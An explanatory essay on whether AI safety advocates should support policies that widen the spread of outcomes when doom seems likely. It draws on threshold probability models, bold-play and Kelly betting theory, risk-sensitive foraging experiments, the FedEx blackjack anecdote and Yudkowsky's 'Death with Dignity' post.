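# Policies that increase the variance of AI outcomes, and whether they are a mistake when governments may intervene forcefully

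## What it means for a policy to increase the variance of outcomes

A policy toward advanced artificial intelligence (AI) increases the variance of outcomes if it makes both much better and much worse outcomes more likely, whatever it does to the average. People who worry that AI could cause human extinction disagree about whether to support such policies. Some think a gamble makes sense when catastrophe is otherwise likely, but others think it is a mistake while governments still have time to act.

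An AI safety advocate might have to choose which of two candidates to help become head of a national AI regulator. The first will predictably add a few reporting duties for AI companies, pay for some testing and change nothing else. The second is unpredictable, and may either impose strict controls on the most powerful systems or remove every existing control. The advocate expects the two to do equally well on average, and has to decide whether the second candidate's wider range of possible outcomes counts for him, against him or not at all.

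### The basic terms

Variance measures how spread out the possible results are. It is the average of their squared distances from the mean, weighted by probability. In symbols, Var(X) = E[(X − μ)²], where X is the result, μ is its mean and E denotes this weighted average. For example, a score from 0 to 10 could represent the strength of the safety controls in force when dangerous AI systems arrive. The predictable official produces a 4 or a 6 with equal probability, so the mean is 5 and the variance is 1. The unpredictable official produces a 0 or a 10 with equal probability, which gives the same mean but a variance of 25.

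A mean-preserving spread widens a distribution without changing its average. Replacing the predictable official with the unpredictable one is an example. The spread is equivalent to adding a fair gamble to each original result. A score of 4 becomes a 60% chance of 0 and a 40% chance of 10, which still averages 4. A score of 6 becomes a 40% chance of 0 and a 60% chance of 10, which still averages 6. Together, the two gambles produce the unpredictable official's even chances of 0 and 10.

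Real policies seldom leave the average unchanged. If the unpredictable official had only a 40% chance of imposing strict controls, his average would fall to 4 and his variance would be 24. Backing him would still increase the variance, but it would also worsen the average. Mean-preserving spreads are useful because they hold the average fixed, which isolates the effect of spread.

Suppose the score is 1 if humanity avoids catastrophe and 0 if it does not. If the probability of avoiding catastrophe is p, the average score is p and the variance is p(1 − p). Any two policies with the same average then have the same variance, so a mean-preserving spread is impossible. A claim that a policy "raises variance" must therefore be about a quantity with more than two levels, such as the strength of controls or the quality of safety research, that affects the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

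The catastrophe in question, usually called doom, is human extinction or permanent loss of human control caused by AI. For example, people might survive but never again be able to overrule the AI systems that run their armies and economies. Other writers use the word more loosely. *Varieties of Doom* describes seven layers of doom and treats them as morally distinct. The outermost is "existential ennui", a subjective sense that the social world is ending. Someone who counts ennui as doom will report a much higher probability of doom than someone who counts only extinction and loss of control, even if they agree on every fact.

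A timeline is the time left until AI systems are powerful enough to cause doom. If such systems arrive in 2034, the timeline as of 2026 is eight years. *Broad Timelines*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, instead measures the time until AI has truly transformative effects on the world, and argues that the evidence is too thin for anyone to be sure of the date. The forum discussion of the essay quotes the author's three examples of such effects: AI becoming able to take over from humanity if misaligned, meaning if its aims diverged from what people want; half of all people becoming permanently unemployable; and the global rate of technological progress doubling. The first is closest to the definition used here. The three effects could happen years apart, so two people who give the same number of years may be talking about different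 events.

The default outcome is what one expects to happen if nobody adopts the policy being judged, including any later government action. For the advocate, the default includes any AI law that the legislature would pass three years from now no matter which official took the post. Leaving out that law would make the default look worse than it is and make a gamble look better.

Forceful government intervention means binding state action strong enough to change the course of AI development. A licensing regime, a halt, a state takeover of laboratories or an enforced treaty could qualify. For example, a statute might forbid large training runs without a licence and let inspectors close the data centres of companies that disobey. A voluntary pledge by the same companies would not qualify. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* discusses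 the related idea of "extraordinary" intervention and gives three criteria for it. One is that the intervention bypasses normal governance and relies on unilateral authority, such as an emergency declaration or an executive order. An intervention need not meet all three, but the more it meets, the stronger the justification it needs. Forceful intervention does not have to bypass normal governance, since a legislature can pass a strict licensing statute in the ordinary way. An emergency order that nobody enforces would bypass normal governance but have little effect on AI development.

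### Drastic, uncertain and harmful policies

People often call a policy "high-variance" when they mean that it is drastic, that they cannot tell what it would do, or that it would probably do harm. The table below uses the 0-to-10 score again, with numbers chosen only to show how the cases differ.

| Policy | Possible scores | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back the predictable official | 4 or 6, equal chances | 5 | 1 |
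| Back the unpredictable official | 0 or 10, equal chances | 5 | 25 |
| Impose a well-enforced halt | 7 or 8, equal chances | 7.5 | 0.25 |
| Pass a law that the speaker has not studied | 7 for certain; the speaker thinks 3 or 7, equal chances | 7; in the speaker's view, 5 | 0; in the speaker's view, 4 |
| Abolish most safety testing | 1 or 3, equal chances | 2 | 1 |

The size of a policy is a poor guide to its effect on variance. A well-enforced halt on the development of more powerful systems is among the most drastic AI policies, and would disrupt markets, laboratories and diplomacy. But if it worked, it would rule out many of the ways development might go very badly and some of the ways it might go very well, so it could leave a narrower range of outcomes than before. A halt that bound only the careful developers could widen the range, because it would buy time if everyone else was far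 behind but give the lead to the least careful developers if everyone else was close. Appointing a single official changes no law on the day it happens, but may still lead to a very wide range of outcomes.

Ignorance is harder to separate from variance. Suppose a bill would reliably produce a 7, but an advocate who hasn't read it thinks a 3 is equally possible. Reading the bill would remove that uncertainty, whereas no amount of reading would remove the uncertainty about what an official who decides by whim will do. The distinction matters in practice only if there is time to learn more. An advocate who must choose tonight without learning more has to treat both kinds of uncertainty as variance, while one who can wait a month can study the bill before choosing.

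Most of the variance assigned to long-range AI policies may reflect ignorance. *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* draws on the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, to argue that forecasts quickly lose accuracy as their horizon lengthens. The essay accepts that forecasts over twelve months, and even five years, may be reasonable, but considers longer ones almost useless for policy. It contrasts them with actuarial tables, which rest on base rates, the known frequencies of past events. An insurer can measure how much house fires vary across a city, but nobody has a comparable record of AI regulators and the outcomes that followed from them, so a variance figure for an unpredictable official is a judgement rather than a measurement. The objection applies equally to confident predictions of doom and confident predictions that governments will prevent it.

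The remaining policies are bad on average. In the table, abolishing most safety testing has the same variance as backing the predictable official but a far lower average. Its defender might still call it a gamble, because the word suggests a prize. The mistake will not always be clear from variance alone, since variance measures distance from the average in either direction. For example, if a policy turns a certain score of 5 into a 90% chance of 5 and a 10% chance of 0, variance rises from 0 to 2.25 even though no outcome has improved. A variance-increasing policy in the sense used here has to raise the chance of something much better. Its supporters should be able to say what that outcome is, how the policy would bring it about, and roughly how likely it is.

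### The two positions

Supporters of bold moves assume that doom is likely by default. A small, safe improvement would then leave the world in nearly as much danger as before. A failed gamble would lose little, because things would probably have ended badly anyway, while a successful one could save everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for his warnings about extinction from AI, expressed this pessimism in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, where AGI means artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the mental work people do. He attributed his pessimism mainly to technical difficulties. Even if the social situation improved vastly, he argued, a handful of major governments unwilling to start nuclear wars over the matter could not stop somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone three months or two years later. He did not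 recommend gambling in that passage. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* offers a rule for people in such a position, and takes its title from advice to players of the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is likely to lose should stop trying to limit the damage and play for the few draws that could still win.

Opponents of such gambles start from a longer horizon. If years remain, evidence about the danger will accumulate, and governments may respond with licences, halts or treaties, so the default outcome includes corrections that nobody has yet made. Opponents place great value on steering, which means correcting course as events develop, and they fear irreversible losses that remove the chance to do so. They also object to planning around a single date. An advocate who is certain that dangerous systems are three years away may accept a gamble that looks poor after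 giving proper weight to the possibility of fifteen. No standard statement combines long timelines and plausible government action into one case against variance, so the argument has to be assembled from several sources. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, argues that different strategies make sense under short and long timelines. *Broad Timelines* argues for planning under deep uncertainty about the date. The claims about irreversible loss and government behaviour come from elsewhere.

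### Questions for judging a policy

A judge of a variance-increasing policy needs answers to five questions, and it helps to take them in order.

1. Is success likely by default? An advocate who puts the chance of doom at 10% has a great deal to lose from a gamble, and one who puts it at 90% has much less. Any answer given at this stage is provisional, because the default outcome includes later government action, which the last two questions examine.

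2. Can losses be corrected? If the unpredictable official repeals a reporting rule, his successor can restore it. If he lets a company publish the weights of a dangerous system, the numbers that a copy of the system needs in order to run, nobody can call the copies back. Both count as bad outcomes of the same appointment, and only the reporting rule leaves room for steering.

3. How much time is left? A correction that takes four years is worth nothing if dangerous systems arrive in two. Since nobody knows the date, the judge has to consider a range of timelines. Forethought suggests looking at two things for each timeline: how probable it is, and how much good a given strategy would be expected to do if it came true. The note calls the latter "leverage". A policy can have high leverage on a short timeline and still be a poor choice if that timeline is improbable or if the policy does serious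 damage on the longer ones.

4. Would governments act? Time is of little use if nobody in power uses it. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* addresses this in *Won’t the situation get better once governments get more involved?* and describes a standoff in which each side relies on the other. Some people on the technical side imagine that somebody else will solve the problem, while most people in politics seem to think that the technical community will. In June 2025 an adviser on AI policy told the page's authors that Congress generally did not seem to believe AI companies' explicit statements about what they were working on. This is one adviser's impression at one date, and it bears on what legislators believed then more than on what they would do after a frightening incident.

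5. Would governments act well? A government could halt the careful developers and miss the secretive ones, or take over a laboratory and then race a rival state. Even a restriction that works has costs. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that limits on companies can cut the public off from beneficial uses of a technology in order to stop misuse by a small number of people. The answers to the last two questions have to be multiplied. If a judge gives governments a 50% chance of acting forcefully in time, and a 40% chance of acting well if they do act, the chance of a helpful intervention is 20%. The other 30% is forceful action that fails or does harm, and it belongs in the default outcome as well.

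## When a wider spread of outcomes raises the chance of success

If survival and doom are the only possible outcomes, policies can be compared by the probability of survival alone, and variance doesn't matter in itself. A 10% chance of survival and a 90% chance have the same variance, 0.09, but the 90% chance is clearly better. Cautious and reckless people should both choose the policy that makes survival more likely.

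A wider spread of outcomes can affect the chance of survival only if the outcomes differ in something survival depends on, such as how prepared the world is when dangerous AI systems arrive. Suppose humanity survives if preparedness reaches a certain threshold, and not otherwise. In the earlier example, the predictable official would bring preparedness to 4 or 6, and the unpredictable one to 0 or 10. The unpredictable official succeeds half the time whether the threshold is 3, 5 or 7. The predictable one always succeeds at 3, succeeds half the time at 5 and always fails at 7, so of these three thresholds, the wider spread helps only at 7.

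The effect also depends on which results the added gamble replaces. With the threshold still at 5, replacing only the predictable official's 4 with a 60% chance of 0 and a 40% chance of 10 raises the chance of success from 50% to 70%, because a 4 would have failed anyway. Replacing only his 6 with a 40% chance of 0 and a 60% chance of 10 lowers it from 50% to 30%. Both changes are mean-preserving spreads, since the average stays at 5.

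### The threshold formula

Preparedness depends on many separate influences, so a bell-shaped normal distribution is a convenient first model of it. Let X be the level of preparedness, μ its mean, σ its standard deviation (the square root of the variance) and c the threshold. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 comes out at or below z. Subtracting the mean from X and dividing by σ turns X into such a variable, so

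P(success) = P(X ≥ c) = 1 − Φ((c − μ)/σ) = Φ((μ − c)/σ).

The last step uses the symmetry of the bell curve. The fraction (μ − c)/σ is the distance from the threshold to the mean in standard deviations. Increasing σ shrinks that distance towards zero, which moves the chance of success towards 50%, whether it started above or below.

| Mean preparedness | Success if σ = 1 | Success if σ = 2 | Success if σ = 10 |
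|---|---|---|---|
| One unit below the threshold | 16% | 31% | 46% |
| At the threshold | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One unit above the threshold | 84% | 69% | 54% |

Doubling the spread nearly doubles the chance of survival for a world whose mean outcome is one unit below the threshold, but lowers it by 15 percentage points for a world one unit above. While the mean stays below the threshold, widening the spread can't raise the chance of survival above 50%. Going higher requires raising the mean.

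The formula also shows how large a drop in the mean a wider spread can offset. If a world is one unit short of the threshold with σ = 1, a policy that doubles σ can lower the mean by up to one more unit without reducing the chance of success. At that limit the chance stays at 16%, because (−2)/2 equals (−1)/1. If the world is instead one unit above the threshold, the same policy would have to raise the mean by a full unit to keep the chance of success unchanged. Very far from the threshold, changing the spread makes little difference. At five units short, doubling σ from 1 to 2 raises the chance of success from almost nothing to 0.6%.

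Rudolph, Chernova and Ravichandar (2021), in *Desperate Times Call for Desperate Measures*, applied the same reasoning to teams of robots whose combined abilities, such as payload or fuel, have to meet a minimum. Their method selects low-variance teams when the average team would meet the requirement and high-variance teams when it would not. In 100 simulated problems with three tasks each, it generally gave higher chances of success than methods that ignored variance or always avoided it. The simulations assumed normal distributions with known means and variances, so they show that the method can work under those assumptions, but not that real problems satisfy them.

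Nobody knows where the threshold for surviving advanced AI lies, and this uncertainty weakens the effect. If the threshold is normally distributed around c with standard deviation τ, independently of preparedness, the chance of success becomes Φ((μ − c)/√(σ² + τ²)). With τ = 2 and mean preparedness one unit below c, doubling σ from 1 to 2 raises that chance from 33% to 36%. If the threshold were known to be c, the same change would raise it from 16% to 31%. Supporters of a gamble who are very unsure what survival requires should therefore expect the gamble to help less.

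The 50% dividing line depends on the distribution being symmetric. When the mean is below the threshold, stretching any distribution about its mean either raises the chance of success or leaves it unchanged. In a symmetric distribution, half the probability lies above the mean, so a mean below the threshold goes with a chance of success below 50%. In a skewed distribution, the chance of success can be below 50% even when the mean is above the threshold. Suppose that preparedness is usually poor and occasionally superb, following an exponential distribution, which exceeds its own mean only 37% of the time. If the mean is a tenth of a standard deviation above the threshold, the chance of success is 41%, and doubling the spread lowers it to 39%. In the mirror image of this distribution, preparedness is usually good but occasionally collapses. If the mean is a tenth of a standard deviation below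 the threshold, the chance of success is 59%, and doubling the spread raises it to 61%. Knowing that doom is more likely than not is therefore not enough to determine whether more spread would help.

### Graded outcomes and attitudes to risk

Expected-utility theory is the standard account of choice under uncertainty. It assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and ranks actions by their average utility, weighted by probability. If survival has utility 1 and doom has utility 0, the average is just the probability of survival. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, give three bets with the same expected utility, 4.5, to show what such an average leaves out:

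- Bet A is a coin flip that wins 10 or loses 1.
- Bet B is a coin flip that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001.
- Bet C is a lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of winning about 5,500,000 and a near certainty of losing 1.

If the payoffs are in units of utility, the theory treats the three bets as equally good, though few people would agree. Suppose instead that the payoffs are in dollars, and that a penniless bettor will die tomorrow without a million-dollar operation. Bet B gives her a 50% chance of living, C gives her one in a million and A gives her none. Even an extremely risk-averse person should take B, because it gives her the best chance of survival despite having a wider spread in dollars than A. The same reasoning applies to a world that is less prepared than it needs to be.

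Attitudes to risk matter when there are more than two grades of outcome. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that most people are at least somewhat averse to risk in most situations, in ways that expected-utility theory cannot represent. Their main example comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Both choices involve exchanging an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million, so no set of utilities can justify accepting the exchange in one case and refusing it in the other. People disagree about whether choosing this way is irrational. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes will demand more from a gamble that could produce several grades of disaster.

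The effect of spread also depends on how value changes with preparedness. *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023) describes the general rule, Jensen's inequality. Spread lowers the expected value when each additional unit of preparedness brings less benefit than the one before, and raises it when each brings more. A threshold fits neither case, because value is flat on both sides of it and jumps at the threshold itself.

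With two thresholds, a moderate spread can be best. In an example from Houston and Rosenström, an animal needs one amount of food to survive the night and a larger amount to breed as well. Death is worth 0, survival alone is worth 5 and survival with breeding is worth 7. Suppose the average meal is enough to survive on but not enough to breed. A fixed meal is then worth 5. An even chance of survival alone or survival with breeding is worth 6, but an even chance of death or survival with breeding is worth only 3.5. An AI policy could have the same structure if surviving in poor shape were still worth a great deal. Bold moves would then risk more than a simple choice between survival and doom suggests.

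Some outcomes may be worse than extinction, such as a future in which AI systems keep people alive in permanent misery. Suppose success is worth 1, extinction 0 and the worse outcome −k, and that success requires a result at least one unit above the mean, while the worse outcome occurs more than three units below it. Doubling the standard deviation σ from 1 to 2 raises the chance of success from 16% to 31% and the chance of the worse outcome from 0.1% to 6.7%. This raises the expected value only if k is below about 2.3, the ratio of the two increases. Someone who thinks the worse outcome is five times as bad as success is good should refuse the gamble, even though it nearly doubles the chance of success.

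### Bold and timid play

A gambler can also make many small bets instead of one large one. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied this choice in a theory of gambling that began with a simple casino game. The gambler wants to reach a fixed sum, and each bet wins or loses the amount staked. Bold play means staking everything, or just enough to reach the goal if that is less. Timid play means staking the smallest amount allowed.

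*Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (Schweinsberg, 2005) summarises the main results. Dubins and Savage proved that bold play gives the best chance of reaching the goal when each bet has less than a 50% chance of winning. Sheldon Ross showed that timid play is best when the chance is above 50% and stakes are whole numbers.

Suppose a gambler has 5 units, needs 10 and bets at even money. If p is the chance of winning each bet, a gambler who bets one unit at a time reaches 10 with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)⁵).

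| Chance of winning each bet | Unit bets succeed | One all-in bet succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 27% | 45% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 73% | 55% |

This is because a gambler with a 45% chance of winning each bet loses an average of 0.1 units for every unit staked. One all-in bet stakes 5 units, so it loses 0.5 on average and leaves 4.5. Since the gambler ends with either 10 units or nothing, that average means a 45% chance of success. *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry* (Ekhad and Zeilberger, 2011) gives a formula for the length of such a game, by which unit bets last about 23 rounds on average. They lose about 2.3 units in total, leaving an average of 2.7 and a 27% chance of success. At 55%, the gambler gains an average of 0.1 units per unit bet, so playing about 23 rounds helps.

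Whether bold or timid play works better depends on whether each bet is favourable, not on how far the gambler is from the goal. A gambler who already has 9 of the 10 units needed and wins 45% of bets succeeds 86% of the time with bold play and 79% with timid play. This result assumes that stopping at 9 counts as failure. If 9 units were enough to live on, the gambler would do best to stop betting.

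Limits on the size of bets complicate the advice to stake as much as possible, known as bold play. Suppose a gambler with 0.49 needs 1 and may stake at most 0.3 at a time. If she stakes 0.3 and loses, she has 0.19, and three wins in a row take her only to 0.98. If she stakes 0.29 and loses, she has 0.20, and three wins in a row take her exactly to 1. When wins are rare enough, the smaller stake is better. Schweinsberg shows that when the cap is an irrational number, always staking the maximum is not optimal at any unfavourable odds. He also reports Dubins's finding that bold play can fail when the chance of winning depends on how much the gambler has. Real advocates face limits on what they can stake, and their odds change with their standing, so these theorems don't justify taking every available gamble at full size.

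### Betting against a deadline

Timid play at good odds depends on having enough rounds for the advantage to accumulate. Ekhad and Zeilberger consider a gambler who has to pay a debt within T rounds or be killed. Let f(i, T) be the best achievable chance of success with i units and T rounds left. If p is the chance of winning a round and x is the stake, then

f(i, T) = the largest value, over all allowed x, of (1 − p) f(i − x, T − 1) + p f(i + x, T − 1).

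The calculation works backwards from the deadline, when the chance of success is 1 for a gambler who has reached the goal and 0 for anyone else.

The recurrence shows that the gambler with 5 units, who needs 10 and wins 55% of bets, can do no better with four rounds or fewer than to stake everything at once, which succeeds 55% of the time. With five rounds, a plan that opens with a stake of 2 or 3 units succeeds 55.3% of the time. Betting one unit at a time succeeds 73% of the time without a deadline, but only 17% of the time within ten rounds. In AI policy, a round might be a legislative session or a research project that could finish before dangerous systems arrive.

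However, a gambler in a hurry does not always need to bet everything at once. Ekhad and Zeilberger also consider a gambler who has $100, needs $200 and wins 60% of bets. Betting everything at once succeeds 60% of the time. Betting a dollar at a time almost always succeeds, but takes 500 rounds on average. Betting about a tenth of current wealth each round succeeds 99.99% of the time and takes about 45 rounds, so a gambler with time for 100 rounds has no reason to bet everything at once.

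Browne (1999), in *Reaching goals by a deadline*, solved a continuous version of the problem, in which an investor divides money between a safe asset and a risky one. *The Kelly growth optimal strategy with a stop-loss rule* (2013) restates his solution. Let w be current wealth and b the target, both adjusted for the safe rate of return. Let t be the time left, s the volatility of the risky asset, and θ its average return above the safe rate divided by s. Write ν for Φ⁻¹(w/b), where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ, and φ for the height of the bell curve. The best chance of success and the fraction of wealth to put in the risky asset are

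P(success) = Φ(ν + θ√t) and stake = φ(ν) / (s√t Φ(ν)).

For an investor with half the target, s = 20% a year and θ = 0.3, the formulas give these values:

| Time left | Fraction of wealth in the risky asset | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 16 years | 1.0 | 88% |
| 4 years | 2.0 | 73% |
| 1 year | 4.0 | 62% |
| 3 months | 8.0 | 56% |

A fraction above 1 means borrowing to invest. An investor who is still halfway to the target doubles the stake each time the remaining time falls to a quarter of what it was. The stake formula does not include the average return, so an investor with a given shortfall and a given time left takes the same gamble whether the odds are good or merely fair, although good odds raise the chance of success.

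*Optimal Payoffs under State-dependent Preferences* (2013) calls this approach "essentially an all-or-nothing strategy", because the investor ends with either the target or nothing. In practice she could do worse. *Hedging Goals* (2021) points out that an investor who adjusts her holdings only at intervals, without further safeguards, risks losing far more than her original capital. Maximising the chance of reaching a goal gives no weight to how badly one misses it. This is harmless if every miss is equally bad, as when every failure means extinction, but not if some failures would be worse than extinction.

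*Portfolio Choice with Competing Precautionary and Accumulation Goals* (Campbell, Capponi and Parashar, 2026) studies households that save for retirement while also needing a reserve for emergencies. It finds that a shorter horizon leads to more risk-taking. In its calculations, a household that starts at 25 with $100,000 does about as well on its combined goals as one that starts at 50 with $1.07 million. In its simplest model, a household has a single even-money bet left. The household has a 50% chance of reaching the sum it needs if it already has at least half, and no chance otherwise, whatever it stakes. A shortage of time can therefore justify a gamble only if the gamble could plausibly close the whole gap.

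### Risk-sensitive foraging

Biologists reached a similar rule by asking how an animal should feed if it might starve overnight. According to the energy-budget rule, an animal should prefer a steady food supply if its average intake will meet its needs, and a variable one if that intake will fall short.

*Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)* (Caraco, 1981) reports 84 experiments with four juncos, which are small North American songbirds. A junco in Caraco's aviaries ate about 765 millet seeds in a ten-hour day to maintain its weight. It ate 163 of them in the first 90 minutes, which left 602 for the remaining eight and a half hours. Before each experiment, birds on a positive energy budget went one hour without food. They then received 120 seeds an hour, which was more than enough. Birds on a negative budget went four hours without food and then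 received 60 seeds an hour, which was far too little. Birds on a balanced budget went two hours without food and then received 90 an hour.

At one feeding station the birds always got the same number of seeds. At the other they were equally likely to get a smaller or a larger number, with the same average as the first station. The birds learned what each station offered over 24 trials, then made 25 free choices. Caraco counted 18 or more choices of one station as a preference.

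| Energy budget | Experiments | Preferred constant food | Preferred variable food | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 34 | 26 | 2 | 6 |
| Balanced | 30 | 11 | 3 | 16 |
| Negative | 20 | 0 | 19 | 1 |

The switch is striking, but only three birds took part at each budget level, so the 84 experiments are not independent. The juncos gambled when the rule predicts they would, but Caraco's results fit the survival explanation awkwardly because, on his figures, gambling could not have met the birds' needs. A bird on the negative budget could expect 270 more seeds that day. The variable station gave at most double the average, so even a bird that won every gamble until dark would have collected 540 seeds, short of the 602 it needed. Caraco also reported a reviewer's warning that animals in chronically poor surroundings might do better to cut their energy needs and keep avoiding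 risk.

Later evidence is mixed. *Intersection of effort and risk* cites another experiment in which juncos preferred variable food when the temperature fell and they needed more energy. In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, by contrast, well-fed mice were indifferent to risk, and mice deprived of food or water avoided it. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats avoided risky food patches when travel between patches was quick and became indifferent when it was slow. Houston and Rosenström list many experiments in which animals chose variable food, but conclude that no simple general account yet fits the evidence.

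Part of the trouble may be that the original rule is too coarse. *On the origin of risk sensitivity* proposes a gradual version, and *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* explains that under it animals with very low or very high budgets should be nearly indifferent to risk. The threshold formula implies the same, since spread has little effect on the chance of success when the mean is far from the threshold. Houston and Rosenström also note that an animal below its survival threshold with hours of daylight left can still reach it, so a temporary shortfall is less dangerous then than at dusk.

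These experiments suggest that a rule that is correct in a simple model can predict real choices poorly, because real situations contain options and drawbacks that the model leaves out. They don't show how people should choose AI policies. The argument for a wider spread when the average outcome is below the threshold is arithmetic, and doesn't depend on how juncos behave.

### Bets whose losses compound

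The Kelly rule, which J. L. Kelly published in 1956, applies to someone who bets repeatedly, keeps whatever she has and has no fixed target. If she wins with probability p at even money, she stakes a fraction 2p − 1 of her current wealth each time, which is 10% when p is 55%. This fraction gives the fastest long-run growth, because wins and losses multiply her wealth instead of adding to it. If she loses half of her money, she has to double what remains to recover.

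Overbetting can therefore ruin someone who has the odds in her favour. The table shows 100 bets, each with a 55% chance of winning, and the typical result assumes 55 wins and 45 losses.

| Fraction staked each time | Average final wealth | Typical final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 times the start | 1.6 times the start |
| 20% | 7.2 times the start | About the same as the start |
| 40% | 51 times the start | 1% of the start |

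When bettors stake 40% of their wealth each time, most lose nearly everything, but a few extremely lucky runs pull up the average. When they stake 100%, a single loss leaves them with nothing. Someone maximising average wealth would still stake everything each time. The Kelly bettor refuses, and she bets like someone maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, for whom total ruin is infinitely bad.

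The chance of survival compounds in the same way. If a policy leads to 20 independent gambles, each with a 5% chance of extinction, humanity has only a 36% chance of surviving them all. An advocate who judges each gamble alone may find every one acceptable and overlook their combined risk. The Kelly formula can't supply the right stake for AI policy, because it assumes a long series of bets at known odds, and because nobody can stake a tenth of humanity's survival and keep the rest safe.

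Kelly's rule and bold play lead to opposite choices on a bet that wins only 45% of the time. The Kelly fraction, 2p − 1, is negative at that probability, so the Kelly bettor stakes nothing, while the gambler who needs 10 units stakes everything. The Kelly bettor can keep her money and wait for better odds, but the gambler who declines is left with a sum that is no use to her.

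## The case for bold moves when doom looks likely

A gambler who can neither use what she has nor wait for better odds gains nothing from caution. Some people think that humanity is in her position. Their argument has four premises:

1. Doom is the default outcome.
2. Ordinary efforts, such as modest regulation and steady safety research, will not change that.
3. A bold move has some chance of success.
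4. Humanity loses little if the move fails, because doom was coming anyway.

Let d be the chance of survival with the best ordinary efforts, g the chance that the gamble succeeds, and r the chance of survival if it fails. If success guarantees survival, the gamble is better when g + (1 − g)r > d, or equivalently when g > (d − r)/(1 − r).

| Survival with ordinary efforts | Survival after a failed gamble | Chance of success the gamble needs |
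|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | More than 2% |
| 30% | 0% | More than 30% |
| 30% | 20% | More than 12.5% |

If ordinary efforts leave only a 2% chance of survival, a gamble with a 5% chance of success is worth taking. Humanity has little to lose if that estimate is right, because a failed gamble can destroy at most those 2 percentage points, unless failure could bring something worse than extinction. The argument therefore depends mostly on the estimated chance of survival under ordinary efforts, and someone who sets it too low will also underestimate what the gamble puts at risk.

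### The comparison with a failing firm

Start-up founders have a similar rule about money. A firm is "default-dead" if, on its present course, it will run out of cash before it breaks even, and "default-alive" otherwise. A contributor to a forum discussion of AI strategy repeats the usual advice that default-dead firms should pursue high-variance strategies, while default-alive firms should not bet a large part of their value, even when the odds favour them.

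The contributor's example is FedEx, which in its early years had about $5,000 left and a $24,000 fuel bill. Its founder, Fred Smith, took the $5,000 to Las Vegas and won $27,000 at blackjack, which kept the company running for another week. Fox Business' *How Fred Smith rescued FedEx from bankruptcy by playing blackjack* tells the same story.

The blackjack story is best treated as an anecdote, because Frock saw the bank balance for himself but had only Smith's word for where the money came from. Now I Know's *How FedEx Gambled Its Way to Success* quotes the memoir of Roger Frock, then head of operations, who found nearly $32,000 in the company's account one Monday and asked Smith about it. When Frock asked how he could have risked the last $5,000, Smith replied that it made no difference, because the planes couldn't have flown without fuel anyway. Gazeta's *O empresário que salvou a FedEx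 da falência*, a Brazilian account, adds that Smith later mentioned the gamble several times.

Smith's reasoning was sound if the firm really had no other way to pay, but his odds were poor. Casino games slightly favour the house, so a player trying to turn $5,000 into $24,000 succeeds at most 5 times in 24, or about 21% of the time. The win also didn't save the company. By mid-1974 FedEx was losing almost $1 million a month, according to A Gazeta, so $27,000 would cover less than a day's losses. The gamble bought a little time, but Liverance (2026), in *FedEx Was Down to Its Last $5,000*, credits the rescue to the $11 million that Smith raised next. Anyone who proposes a similar gamble over AI has to explain what would happen after a win.

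The forum contributor then asks whether humanity would be default-alive or default-dead without transformative AI. One reply gives humanity a 90% chance of surviving for many millennia. Another considers survival for several more decades almost certain, and concludes that working towards a global pause in AI development makes sense. A third argues that humanity is probably default-alive but each person now living will die, so many people may support great risks for the sake of an AI that could make them immortal.

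If those replies are right, the comparison gives humanity no reason to build dangerous AI as an escape from other threats. It supports gambling only if we also assume that somebody will build such AI anyway. Humanity would then resemble a firm running out of money, except that the danger would come from particular companies and governments, which might still change course.

### "Death with Dignity"

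Yudkowsky accepts the pessimistic premises but still warns against desperate gambles. On 1 April 2022 he announced a "Death with Dignity" strategy for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research organisation he co-founded. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, and that people working on it should therefore aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. Readers could take the announcement as an April Fools' joke, but Jeffrey Ladish, who replied to it in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, had heard Yudkowsky say much the same on other days.

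Yudkowsky used "dignity" to mean an improvement in humanity's odds of survival, which are the chance of survival divided by the chance of doom. He measured it on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of the odds earns one point. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% earns about one point, and so does raising it from 50% to 67%, although the second change increases the chance of survival by about 170 times as much. He chose the measure partly to keep people motivated. Someone who doubles a tiny chance of survival still sees it round to 0% before and after, but can take some satisfaction in the point.

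The scale also affects whether a gamble looks worth taking. Suppose the chance of survival is 10%, and a gamble would move it to either 19% or 1% with equal probability. The average remains 10%, so a person who counts only the chance of survival is indifferent. A person who averages dignity points would refuse, because the improvement adds about 1.1 points and the setback subtracts about 3.5.

One of Yudkowsky's reasons for distrusting desperate schemes is that people who adopt them tend to stack up convenient assumptions. An advocate might say that everyone will die unless a certain plan works, so she may as well assume it will. At the next obstacle, she says the same thing. Yudkowsky argued that if expected utility could ever justify risking everything on an improbable assumption, it could do so only once, and that people who reason this way rarely keep count. Five independent assumptions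 with a 20% chance each would all be true only about one time in 3,000.

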